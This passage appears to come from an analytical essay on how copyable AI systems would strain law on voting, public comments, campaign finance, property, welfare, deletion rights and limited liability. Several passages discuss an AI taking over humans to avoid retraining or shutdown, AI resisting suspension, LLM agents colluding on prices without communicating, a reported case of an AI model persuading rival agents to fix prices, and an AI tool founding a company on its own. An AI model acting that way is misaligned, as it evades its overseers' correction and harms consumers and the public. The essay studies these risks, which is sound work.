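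The argument from Emma's case has a similar difficulty. Political theorists call the dispute over who belongs in a democracy the boundary problem, and a volume from the Institute for Futures Studies includes AI among the possible members. A vote can't settle the question, because somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote. Copying complicates it further. If being subject to the law were enough for a vote, a faction could start a million minds under that law the day before an election. Humans who already live under the law have a claim to a stable say in it, and unlimited admission would take that from them. Their claim justifies controlling how quickly new voters join, but not excluding a single Emma forever.

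### Comments and letters in bulk

AI systems without a vote could still influence politics through speech. Legislators and agencies often treat the number of people who write to them as a sign of public opinion. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

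An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC on net neutrality, or about 50 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. The money went through companies that offered people prizes and similar lures, and that impersonated millions of Americans (CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC*, 2021). The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. A college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million comments for the other side, partly offsetting the industry group's (The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*).

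All this happened before modern language models, so people can file huge numbers of fake comments without AI. AI would mainly make each comment cheaper and more varied. Agencies could group the 2017 comments partly by their repeated wording, but a model can phrase the same argument in a million ways for well under a cent each.

US agencies are supposed to answer the significant arguments raised in a public consultation, however many people make them, so copies that repeat one argument should carry no more weight than a single comment. But they could make everyone else's comments harder to find. Reading 22 million comments at one minute each would take about 180 years of full-time work, and a useful objection from a small business could easily be missed. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) suggests that AI could help policymakers make better use of data, and an agency could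 have a model extract each distinct argument along with the evidence for it.

Legal status would change whether such a campaign was fraudulent. The 2017 campaign was fraudulent largely because it used the names of people who had not agreed to the comments. If each of 8.5 million copies were a legal person with a right to petition the government, each could sign its own name without impersonating anyone, and the Attorney General would have much less to investigate. An agency could no longer discard the comments as fake, though it could still discount them for being repetitive.

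The right to vote would add more weight to AI copies' letters to legislators than legal personhood would. A member of Congress cares about half a million letters because they seem to come from constituents who can vote. Letters from copies that admitted they had no vote would have little effect, which is why today's campaigns need false identities. If the copies could vote, the same letters would pose a real electoral threat.

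### Persuasion and coordinated accounts

AI can also change what human voters think. In *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments in which about 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The training result matters most for copies, because an operator pays for the training once and every copy then has the skill.

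Campaigns differ from conversations in an experiment because people can ignore the message and opponents can reply. A secret experiment on Reddit came closer to real conditions. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted well over a thousand AI-written comments on a forum where users invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a trauma counsellor. The researchers' draft reported that the comments changed users' minds several times as often as human comments. The forum's moderators objected strongly when they learned of the experiment, and the researchers did not publish the results. Users had volunteered to hear opposing views, so the success rate probably wouldn't apply to people who hadn't. But the experiment showed that a few people could run many convincing accounts without users noticing.

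None of those accounts had any legal status, and status would not have made their arguments better. It might not have protected the accounts either, because the constitutional right to free speech in the United States limits the government, and a private platform could close an AI person's account as it closes a human's. Status would matter if a legislature tried to restrict the accounts. Today, a law that limited each operator to ten political accounts would restrict the operator's conduct. If every account belonged to a separate AI person, the same law would silence all but ten of each operator's AI persons, and each one silenced could challenge it.

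Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of speech would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, and they compare this to campaign finance laws that restrict billionaires and corporations. The comparison supports limiting the volume or reach of speech regardless of its content. It is weaker in the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down limits on independent political spending by corporations in 2010.

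### Donations and lawsuits

Limits on campaign donations can fail if people can create new donors. US federal law allowed an individual to give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, and it forbids giving in another person's name. An operator who passed money through a thousand AI agents would break that rule, because the operator would be the real donor. But if the agents were individuals in law and owned their money, together they could lawfully give a candidate $3.5 million per election. Classing them as companies would prevent this, since companies can't give directly to federal candidates. It would not limit independent spending on advertisements, but that spending has no cap per spender, so dividing $1 million among a thousand copies would give them no more power than one copy with the full amount.

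Bostrom and Shulman think campaign finance laws may need revision because those laws depend on coordination being hard for people. A thousand human donors who wanted to act together would have to find one another and agree on a candidate, and some would probably lose interest. Identical copies of an AI system could back the same candidate without these difficulties and without any communication that an investigator could trace.

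Lobbying in person is harder to multiply, because legislators are few and have limited time. Brakel quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears successful corporations with "no human behind" them that lobby politicians and sue people. A human-owned firm can already have AI agents draft bills, briefing papers and lawsuits. Harari's case differs mainly in that nobody could embarrass or dismiss the owner.

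Courts are more exposed to mass filings than legislators are because they have to deal with every properly filed case. Filing a civil suit in a US federal court costs about $400, so 10,000 suits would cost about $4 million, close to what Broadband for America spent on comments. The defendant might have to spend several thousand dollars on each suit, even if every claim was weak. A company with AI lawyers could attempt this today, but it would need 10,000 separate claims, and courts can fine it, combine the cases, or require it to get permission before suing again.

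Those defences depend on recognising the same party when it returns. A person who loses a case generally can't bring the same claim again, but a different person with a similar grievance usually can. Suppose an online shop refuses to serve AI agents, and 50 copies with legal status each sue over being refused. If each has a 5% chance of winning and the cases are independent, at least one copy wins about 92% of the time. An appeal court could stop the series with a ruling that bound the lower courts, and a judge could treat the copies as one party if a single operator directed all the suits. If no one directed them, and they sued only because they reasoned alike, the judge would need a new rule barring a copy from bringing a claim that another copy had lost.

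## Property, public support and the right to keep running

An AI system gains little from winning a lawsuit if it cannot keep the damages, so proposals to let AI systems sue usually let them own property and make contracts as well. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend these private-law rights on the grounds that they would protect humans. Their argument does not depend on AI systems being conscious, only on their responding to incentives, which copying changes.

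### Trade as a reason for peace

The argument concerns future systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead, and have goals that only partly match their owners'. Under present law such a system is property. Its owner will want to retrain it or switch it off once a better-behaved replacement exists, and the courts and police would support the owner. A system that foresaw this would have a reason to disempower humans first, which would give humans who expected it a reason to act sooner.

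Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs, who can each attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000 units of whatever it values. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets zero. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

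A peace treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Courts can, however, enforce small bargains, such as an hour of computing in exchange for a vaccine design. In the model, a completed sale gives each side 3 units. A party that cheats ends up with 2 after a court awards compensation, so both sides keep their word. Three units is far less than the 5,000 from an attack, but an attack ends the game, while trade can continue indefinitely, and after 1,667 sales each side has earned 5,001.

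| | AIs attack | AIs keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans keep trading | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Contracts only work if AI systems also have the other two rights. Without property rights, an AI system could not keep what it earned, and without the right to sue over wrongful harm, it could be robbed or threatened into bad deals. Even with all three rights in place, attacking remains the best response to an opponent who is about to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are too weak to be dangerous, as a costly signal that humans intend to trade.

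The numbers are only illustrative, but it matters that the model treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but this holds only for patient players. If each sale is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, short of 5,000. Larger or more frequent trades would restore the result, so peace depends on the amount of trade relative to what an attacker could seize.

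Salib and Goldstein cite some supporting evidence from humans, a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither population could double overnight, though, as a population of AI copies might. In *44* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Salib accepts that the argument does not apply to AI systems too weak to threaten anyone, or to systems so strong that they could win with few losses. Copying could move a system from the first group towards the second.

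### When the owners are copies

Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as one player, partly on the grounds that if millions of copies have identical goals and can coordinate, they are best described as a single decision-maker. A bloc of copies therefore fits the model as it stands, but may change the payoffs.

In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 40% from fighting and should prefer any peaceful division that gives it more. If copying raised the AIs' chance of victory to 90%, they would expect 72% from war and humans would expect 8%. Both sides could still gain from a peaceful division, but humans would get only between 8% and 28%. Humans who expected this would also have a reason to attack before the copies existed.

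Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, and they warn that private-law rights could stop encouraging peace if a system could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. Their argument therefore supports AI property rights combined with control over copying, not a law that automatically makes every new copy an owner.

Even without going to war, a bloc could take more of the gain from each trade. Suppose a drug design is worth $6 million to a hospital group and costs $1 million in computing to produce. If many AI sellers compete, the price should fall towards $1 million. If they act together and nobody else can supply the design, it could rise to almost $6 million. The hospitals would still gain a little from buying, but they would have much less reason to defend the sellers' rights. In the model, if the copies took 4.5 of the 6 units from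 each sale, they would pass 5,000 units after 1,112 sales, while humans would need 3,334 sales.

Language models can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices and their own sales but could not communicate. They were told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, and the agents often wrote in their plans about avoiding a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how high prices went, so the effect may be easy to strengthen or weaken.

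Agents that can communicate may propose a cartel. In early 2026, the AI testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded rival agents to fix prices in a simulated vending-machine business, after being told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The experiment does not show how much more prone copies are to collude than unrelated models, but copies have an advantage in coordinating. In experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, copies trying to match each other without communicating succeeded more often than different models did.

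Competition law would have difficulty with such a bloc. US law forbids price-fixing agreements but generally allows separate firms to arrive at similar prices on their own. It also treats a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as one business, which cannot conspire with itself but can be sued for abusing a monopoly. Independent AI owners with the same weights would fit neither category well, because they would have no parent company and might never have agreed on anything.

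### Who would own the economy

An AI system that can own property can also save, invest and buy influence. Salib and Goldstein take seriously the objection that their proposal would finance the takeover it aims to prevent. They reply that wealth makes an attack more likely only if it makes the AI so powerful that it would suffer almost no harm from war and gain almost nothing from trade with humans. They think few systems would reach that point, and that systems dangerous enough to reach it would probably have attacked sooner without rights.

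They would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs that own property from improving their own abilities without human oversight or investing in weapons or political influence, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Such penalties are possible because an AI with property has something to lose. But copying would weaken any limit set per owner, as it weakened the copper exchange's limit on contracts in the earlier example.

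This reply is about violence, but AI systems could come to own most of the economy peacefully. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls this "peaceful human disempowerment", a decline in humanity's share of wealth and influence that leaves people alive and their legal rights intact. If AI owners began with 1% of all wealth and increased it by 20% a year while humans increased theirs by 3%, the AIs would own half after about 30 years. By then, human wealth would have grown to 2.4 times its starting level. Whether this is good depends on whether people care more about what they can buy or about who makes the decisions. Salib and Goldstein's model can't be used to answer this, because it includes only each side's own payoff.

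### Wages when workers can be copied

Most people live mainly on their own wages or those of someone in their household, so a growing economy would not necessarily help them. The economist Robin Hanson worked out how copying workers would affect wages in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and later in the book *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson wrote about ems, the software emulations of human minds discussed earlier in connection with voting, but the mechanism applies to any worker that someone can copy.

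If bookkeeping pays $40 an hour and a copy of a skilled bookkeeper costs $5 an hour to run, each additional copy earns $35 an hour more than it costs. Whoever can make copies will keep making them until competition has pushed the wage down to about $5, which humans in the trade would have to accept too. A high wage normally takes several years to attract people into a trade, because they need to train, but a copy arrives fully trained. Hanson pointed out that the wage would fall even if most minds refused to be copied, because a few willing ones could fill every job.

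Legal status would affect who received the profits while wages were falling. If copies were property, the profits would go to their owners. If copies owned their earnings, the first copies would profit, but wages would eventually fall just as far, because copies would still have to pay for their computing and compete with each other. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) cite Hanson's work in warning that wages could fall below what humans need to survive. Older digital minds that needed more hardware for the same work might not survive either.

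Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful because of comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour but pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI system might similarly hire humans so that it could concentrate on its most valuable work.

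The lawyer is short of time, and an AI system can get around that limit by copying itself. But it cannot copy hardware or electricity. Salib and Goldstein conclude that human jobs could last if chips are the scarce resource, since humans don't need AI chips to live. If energy is scarce, the AI would be better off doing the work itself, and humans would have to compete with it for that energy.

The two arguments are consistent if the cost of running a copy can vary. While chips are scarce, their rent reflects their most profitable use. If a copy doing research can pay $50 an hour for its chips, nobody will use those chips for office work that a human does for $15. If manufacturers then build so many chips that the rent falls to $2, a human who is only as productive as a copy can charge little more than $2. Copying can therefore ruin wages only when hardware is also plentiful. Hanson expected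 humans who owned shares or land in such an economy to become rich, and those with only their labour to sell to need support.

### A fund that copies can claim from

Governments could provide public support as a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone. A fund of $1 trillion a year would give 100 million people $10,000 each. If 900 million AI copies also qualified, each recipient would get $1,000.

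The number of copies would probably grow beyond 900 million. If keeping a minimal instance running costs $100 a year, each new copy brings in $900 more than it costs, so anyone who can make copies has a reason to make more. The profit disappears only when there are 10 billion recipients and the payment has fallen to $100, which is enough to keep a copy running but too little for a human to live on. Shulman and Bostrom also conclude, without using these figures, that an equal payment would fall towards what a digital mind needs to subsist.

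A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people consider this discrimination against everyone else. A government could therefore pay each copy its $100 and divide the rest among humans.

| Copies that qualify | Equal payment to all | Payment per human if each copy gets $100 |
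|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 900 million | $1,000 | $9,100 |
| 9.9 billion | $100 | $100 |

Paying according to need helps a great deal at first and removes the profit from making copies just to collect the payment. But it does not protect the fund if people make copies for other reasons, or if copies make more copies because they value having offspring. Rationing by benefit, which means spending money where it buys the most life, would be much worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that a government that did this might have to choose between a year of life for a digital mind and a day for a human.

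The fund could also grow, since working copies could pay tax. To keep the payment at $10,000 for everyone, 900 million copies would have to pay another $9 trillion in tax, or $10,000 each, the same amount they would receive. Copies whose wages barely covered their running costs could not pay that, so the government would have to tax the owners of chips, energy and land. A business could also avoid income tax by splitting its profit among AI persons. If the first $10,000 of each person's income is tax-free, a business that divides $10 billion of profit among a million AI persons pays nothing.

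Shulman and Bostrom test possible rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans. They think societies would restrict reproduction if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. A parent might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. By this test, the same rules would be fair to digital minds that could reproduce as quickly. A bond works well for predictable costs like the $100 a year above, but it does not protect human wages, because the copy's maker could easily recover the money from the copy's work.

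### Dividing resources with digital minds

Basic income raises the broader question of how much a population of digital minds could fairly claim. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human. A digital mind might do so because it needs less energy, runs thousands of times faster and so lives more life per year, or never tires of a pleasure. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that simple utilitarianism seems to require those sacrifices.

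Shulman and Bostrom also list rapid reproduction as a route to this status. The forum post objects that a large population does not make any of its members more efficient. The objection holds for identical copies, but it offers humans little reassurance, because a million copies with human-like interests would still have a million claims, each no stronger than a person's. That total assumes each copy counts separately, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another occurrence of the same one.

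Shulman and Bostrom compare three divisions of the world's resources. Humans get everything in the first, super-beneficiaries get everything in the second, and in the third super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wanted only to maximise total well-being would consider the third about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as the first, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. Since neither side would lose much, they think both should prefer the third division to a gamble on getting everything.

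The 90% figure depends on enormous economic growth and on people gaining little from extra wealth once they are very rich. The world economy now produces roughly $120 trillion a year, and 0.01% of that is $12 billion, or about $1.50 per person. For the human share to match today's total income, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold, a little over 13 doublings. The forum post criticizes the paper for never spelling out the second condition, and notes that Bostrom had earlier suggested that a future society might invent expensive new ways to improve human lives. If it did, the other 99.99% would matter to humans. The post also finds little evidence for the assumption that digital minds will be cheaper to support than people.

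The division could also be hard to maintain, because a tiny, rich minority would own property that a vast majority could take by vote or by force. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. They compare the protected humans to other groups that societies support at some expense, such as the elderly, the white rhino and the British royal family. But they are uneasy about designing minds to consent, since many people would object to parents who engineered a child's loyalties before birth. With copies, a developer would need to instil the preference only once, which would make the method unusually effective but also unusually fragile, since an error in that one design would be present in the whole majority.

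### A right not to be deleted

Money is of no use to an AI system that its operator can erase at will. Salib and Goldstein nevertheless doubt that a right against deletion would prevent conflict on its own. In their model, an AI with this right gets a payoff of 1,500 if it obeys humans who exploit it, compared with 1,000 from mutual war. Humans get 3,500 from exploiting it, compared with 3,000 from leaving it alone. The result is peaceful but fragile. If the gain from a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only that amount to divide with the AI, and no division can give the AI more than 1,000 while leaving humans more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt a promise not to delete it if keeping that promise cost humans money every day.

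Alexander and Simon, who argue for a reversible off-switch, think such a guarantee would help. The right to continued existence that they imagine for a future AI person would include keeping its state over time, protection from permanent deletion, and a single, unified identity. A reversible suspension violates none of these. It limits the system's liberty, which the law already restricts for people in quarantine or awaiting trial. The system would lose less than a detained human does, because it would not age or experience the confinement. It would also have less reason to resist if it could count on waking up again.

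Alexander and Simon sketch a procedure in which a trusted monitoring AI without personhood quickly suspends a system that shows signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons then reviews the decision, and an agent represents the suspended system because it cannot speak for itself. Alexander and Simon accept that a permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion, so they want regular further reviews. In these, the government might have to show that no available retraining method would make the system safe without damaging its autonomy.

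### Millions of short lives

This procedure was designed for a dangerous system that persists, which most instances are not. An instance typically stops because it has finished its task, and nobody resumes it. If each instance held the right to continuity, every completed task would start a suspension that might never end, which by Alexander and Simon's reasoning amounts to deletion.

The cost of respecting the right depends on what an operator would have to save. Consider one that starts a million instances a day, each of which processes 100,000 tokens, on a model built like Llama 3 70B. The operator stores the shared weights only once. The transcripts are small, at about 0.4 megabytes each. The internal data that the model builds up as it reads and writes are far larger, at about 33 gigabytes per instance. With storage at 2 cents per gigabyte per month, these are the costs of keeping one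 year's instances:

| What the operator must keep | Size for 365 million instances | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and one set of weights | About 150 terabytes | About $35,000 |
| Full internal data of every instance | About 12 million terabytes | About $2.9 billion |

The bill would rise every year because the right does not expire. Keeping the transcript instead of the internal data is cheaper and may be enough, since software can rebuild the data almost exactly by running the transcript through the same weights. But someone who thinks an individual lasts only as long as that data might regard the rebuilt instance as a successor. Alexander and Simon's argument assumes that the data is preserved, so a court would have to decide whether being able to rebuild it counts as preserving it.

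Storing suspended instances would be comparatively easy. Giving each one an hour of official attention per year would require about 200,000 full-time staff, unless a court allowed one hearing to cover them all. A right to keep running would be impossible to honour. By the end of the year the operator would have 365 million instances that it could not stop, which may be more instances of today's most capable models than all the AI chips in Li and Bye's estimate could run. Alexander and Simon mention a possible right to energy but do not endorse it.

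Their main protection against these numbers is a strict test for who qualifies. They suggest that a natural person might need a persistent identity, along with abilities such as reasoning and keeping promises, and they doubt that the billions of brief, overlapping instances of a language model have such an identity. A robot would be easier to certify if it had its own long-term memory and dedicated hardware and could not be backed up. Under this test, most short-lived instances would have no right to continuity, so the costs above would not arise.

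But a test based on persistence gives operators a reason to keep their agents from passing it. A company could erase an agent's notes every evening and start a fresh copy each morning, so that no agent acquired a lasting identity. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to favour rapid replacement anyway, because a newer version can earn more on the same hardware. In their view, however, a fully mature mind that could live for centuries but is deleted after an hour may have an especially strong moral claim to more time, or to some form of compensation, because its life was cut so short.

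The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Alexander and Simon think that something can be protected without being a person. Many countries have animal welfare laws without treating animals as persons. If instances can suffer, a similar law could forbid operators to make them suffer, without requiring anyone to keep them. Its cost would depend on how many instances were running at one time, not on how many had ever existed.

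## Limited liability spread over many entities

An AI system that can own property can also owe far more than it owns. In the earlier copper trading example, 200 agents with $20 million between them left their buyers $60 million short. An agent that could never pay for the damage from an accident also has less reason to prevent it.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the legal term for a defendant who has too little money to pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986) analysed it in *The Judgment Proof Problem* with a formal model of how much people spend on avoiding accidents. Someone with $30,000, for example, will treat an accident causing $100,000 of liability exactly like one causing $30,000.

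Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives a simpler version of the model. In it, spending x on care reduces the chance of an accident to p(x), and an accident does harm h. Society is best off with the x that minimises x + p(x)h. But a person with assets y less than h can lose only y, so they minimise x + p(x)y and take less care the smaller y is.

Under limited liability, a company's owners lose only what they put into it if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Even a rich firm can therefore make its operations judgment-proof by placing each one in a separate company with little money.

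### Ten operations in one firm or in ten

A hypothetical firm with $10 million runs ten operations through AI agents. Each operation has a 0.1% chance per year of an accident that causes $10 million in damage. Testing and supervision would cost $5,000 per operation per year and cut that chance to 0.02%.

With all $10 million at stake, this care reduces the firm's expected liability for each operation by 0.08% of $10 million, or $8,000, so it is worth buying. Suppose the firm instead gives each operation to a separate entity with $1 million. An accident can now cost the firm only $1 million, so care saves $800 and no longer pays for itself. These are the expected totals for a year, ignoring the tiny chance of two accidents:

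| | One firm with $10 million | Ten entities with $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care | $50,000 | None |
| Expected harm | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Harm the firm or its entities pay for | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Harm the victims bear | None | $90,000 |
| Care plus harm | $70,000 | $100,000 |

The firm gains $60,000 a year from the split and the victims lose $90,000. The other $30,000 is waste.

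The figures above assume strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Under that rule, an entity needs more than $6.25 million at stake before care is worth its cost. Under a negligence rule, an entity that takes proper care owes nothing, so spending $5,000 on care removes all its expected liability and the threshold falls to $5 million. Shavell proves more generally that negligence rules make the problem less severe. But an entity with $1 million is far below both thresholds.

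Judgment-proof entities also run too many of these operations. An operation benefits society only if it earns more than $7,000 a year, which is the cost of care plus the harm that remains. An entity with $1 million in assets will run one that earns $1,500 a year, because its own expected liability is only $1,000.

The law can also influence people who have no money by threatening them with prison. Shavell lists criminal penalties among the possible remedies but notes that they are costly to impose. Shutting down an AI legal person would be the closest equivalent, but it would deter little in cases like the warehouse lease.

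### Entities that cost almost nothing

Firms were dividing their risks among separate companies long before AI. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries whose workers fell ill many years after exposure to a hazard. Because the damages were large and the delay gave firms time to prepare, they had a strong incentive to move dangerous tasks to separate companies. In a related book chapter, Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

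Outsourcing a risk can also backfire. *Liability and organizational choice*, an article on these strategies, points out that a nearly insolvent contractor takes the wrong amount of care, and concludes that the resulting liability can cost more than the firm saved. That prospect restrains a firm only to the extent that some of the liability still reaches it.

The best evidence on what happens when parent companies bear less liability comes from pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder in some parts of the country to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. Courts elsewhere already applied the narrower rule, which gave Akey and Appel a comparison group in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). Toxic emissions rose by 5.9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. The paper's abstract attributes this to lower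 investment in pollution control, since production did not seem to explain it. A summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) adds that the increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, and from plants whose parents were close to financial distress.

A rise of 5.9% is real but modest. The worked example is more extreme partly because the firm in it has only one precaution to buy or skip, whereas a factory has hundreds, many of them cheap. A factory also faces inspectors, and its owner cannot abandon it and open an identical one the next day.

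An owner of AI agents might be able to do this. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, starts from that possibility in *Personhood for AI Entities*, a paper posted in November 2026. Zucca treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and asset partitioning, which means keeping an entity's money legally separate from its owner's, and asks when such a grant still leaves people with enough reason to take care. The abstract, reprinted by Solum (2026) in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, states the results without the mathematical model behind them, so the figures used to explain them here are illustrations, not Zucca's own.

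Zucca argues that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, their owners can split an activity among many thinly funded ones, making a capital requirement for each entity ineffective. In the example above, a state requirement of $1 million per entity would change nothing, because all ten would comply and an accident victim could still reach only a tenth of the firm's money. Zucca adds that even entities of a few units keep most of the protection from liability. If the firm had to merge its operations into two entities of five each, taking care would save it $4,000 per operation, still less than the care costs.

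A high enough minimum asset requirement would stop the firm from splitting up its operations. If every entity needed $6.25 million, the firm could not afford two and would have to run all ten operations through one. But Shavell shows that such requirements also exclude people who should take part. An operator with $1 million and a single operation earning $50,000 a year could easily cover $7,000 for care and expected harm, yet the rule would shut it out. Shavell therefore finds that the best minimum is always lower than the harm an accident could do, so some of the problem remains.

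### When courts look behind the entity

Courts can sometimes ignore the separation between companies. They pierce the corporate veil when they make a company's owner pay its debts. Under enterprise liability, they treat a group of companies as one business, so that someone harmed by one member can collect from the others. Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi (2023) argue in *Managing risk in corporate groups* that where enterprise liability is weak, groups can contain their risks better by making more of their units separate subsidiaries.

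The New York case of *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) concerned a taxi business that William Carlton had allegedly split among ten similar companies. A cab belonging to one of them ran down a pedestrian. That company had two cabs and only the required minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The pedestrian also sued Carlton, its shareholder, personally, but the state's highest court refused to let that claim proceed as it stood. The judges reasoned that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

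Veil piercing has to be fairly predictable to change what owners do. In the worked example, an entity's own $1 million is always at stake, and the other $9 million is at stake only if a court pierces the veil. Care becomes worth paying for when the owner expects courts to do so in at least 58% of cases. A victim must also find the owner, hire a lawyer and prove something like fraud or serious injustice, and a firm that kept its companies small and its paperwork in order might have done neither of those things. Chesterman thinks the temptation to use companies this way is already a problem in company law and that giving AI systems a similar shield would make it worse.

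Even when entities cost almost nothing to create, a thousand companies with one owner are no harder to treat as one business than ten are, and the owner's motive may be more obvious. These doctrines are harder to apply when nobody chose the structure. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that gives an AI tool a general instruction to make a profit. The tool identifies some of the company's unsold inventions, sets up a new company by itself, and sells medical diagnostic software based on them. If the software harms a patient, the parent can say that it never ordered the product or knew of the new company.

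The article considers veil piercing and successor liability as answers. Successor liability usually makes a new company answer for the old one it replaced, but it can also make the old company answer for the new one when the new one serves to evade liability. Both doctrines fit best where someone set out to avoid paying. A court might find it fairer to hold the parent responsible because it released the tool and kept the profits, whatever it intended.

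Some entities may have no owner at all. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* notes that a model US statute lets a limited liability company continue for 90 days after it loses its last member. An AI agent could do a lot of business in that time. If AI systems were themselves legal persons, they would never have an owner, so a court that pierced the veil would find nobody behind them to hold liable. Courts might still use enterprise liability to treat AI persons that shared money and work as one entity, but not a thousand unconnected ones merely because they ran on the same model.

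### One defect in every entity

Companies that share a model create a different problem from companies that share an owner. Suppose a thousand unrelated companies, each with $1 million in assets, run the same model, and there is a 0.1% chance per year that a hidden defect in it does $10 million of damage at every company at once. The damage would total $10 billion, but the companies could pay only $1 billion.

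None of these companies can do much about the defect, but the developer can. Zucca concludes that a shared model makes the developer's incentive the decisive one, yet under current liability rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm that its defects cause. Suppose extra testing costs the developer $5 million a year and reduces the chance of the defect to 0.02%. The testing prevents $8 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing, but a developer that pays for almost none of that harm has little reason to do it.

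Zucca compares this arrangement to a securitisation. A bank makes loans, bundles them and sells investors claims on the repayments. Some investors take the first losses in return for a higher yield, while holders of senior claims lose money only after the others have lost theirs. A bank that has sold all its loans has less reason to check whether the borrowers can repay, as became obvious in the 2008 financial crisis. American and European rules now generally require someone on the selling side to keep at least 5% of the risk.

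Zucca compares the developer to the bank that made the loans, and the victims to investors who hold the senior claims. The companies that use the model take the first losses, up to the little money they have, and the victims bear the rest. But an investor can study a senior claim and refuse to buy it or demand a better price, while a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot never agreed to take the risk.

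If the developer had to pay 5% of the $9 billion that the companies could not pay, the extra testing would save it only $360,000 a year. Zucca finds that the developer would take efficient care only if it had to bear nearly all of the loss that its customers cannot pay, or the full harm when nobody can observe its safety work.

The example suggests that how much liability a developer needs depends on whether customers can observe testing. Customers who could see that a model was well tested would each pay up to $800 a year more for it, since testing cuts the chance of losing their $1 million by 0.08 percentage points. This would bring the developer up to $800,000. If the developer were also fully liable for the other $9 billion, testing would save it $7.2 million in expected damages, and the two amounts add up to the $8 million that testing is worth to society. If customers can't tell a tested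 model from an untested one, they will pay nothing extra, and the developer has the right incentive only if it is liable for all $10 billion. The comparison with the 5% rule shows how far current practice is from what AI would need. It is not a criticism of the rule, which Zucca acknowledges serves a different purpose.

Moving all liability to the developer would have a drawback, because the companies using a model can also prevent accidents. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a theoretical study of false statements by AI systems, De Chiara, Manna and Singh find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology does. In the ten-operation example, supervision was up to the firm, so it should remain liable for poor supervision. A hidden defect is different, because a small company that pays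 for one is mostly unlucky.

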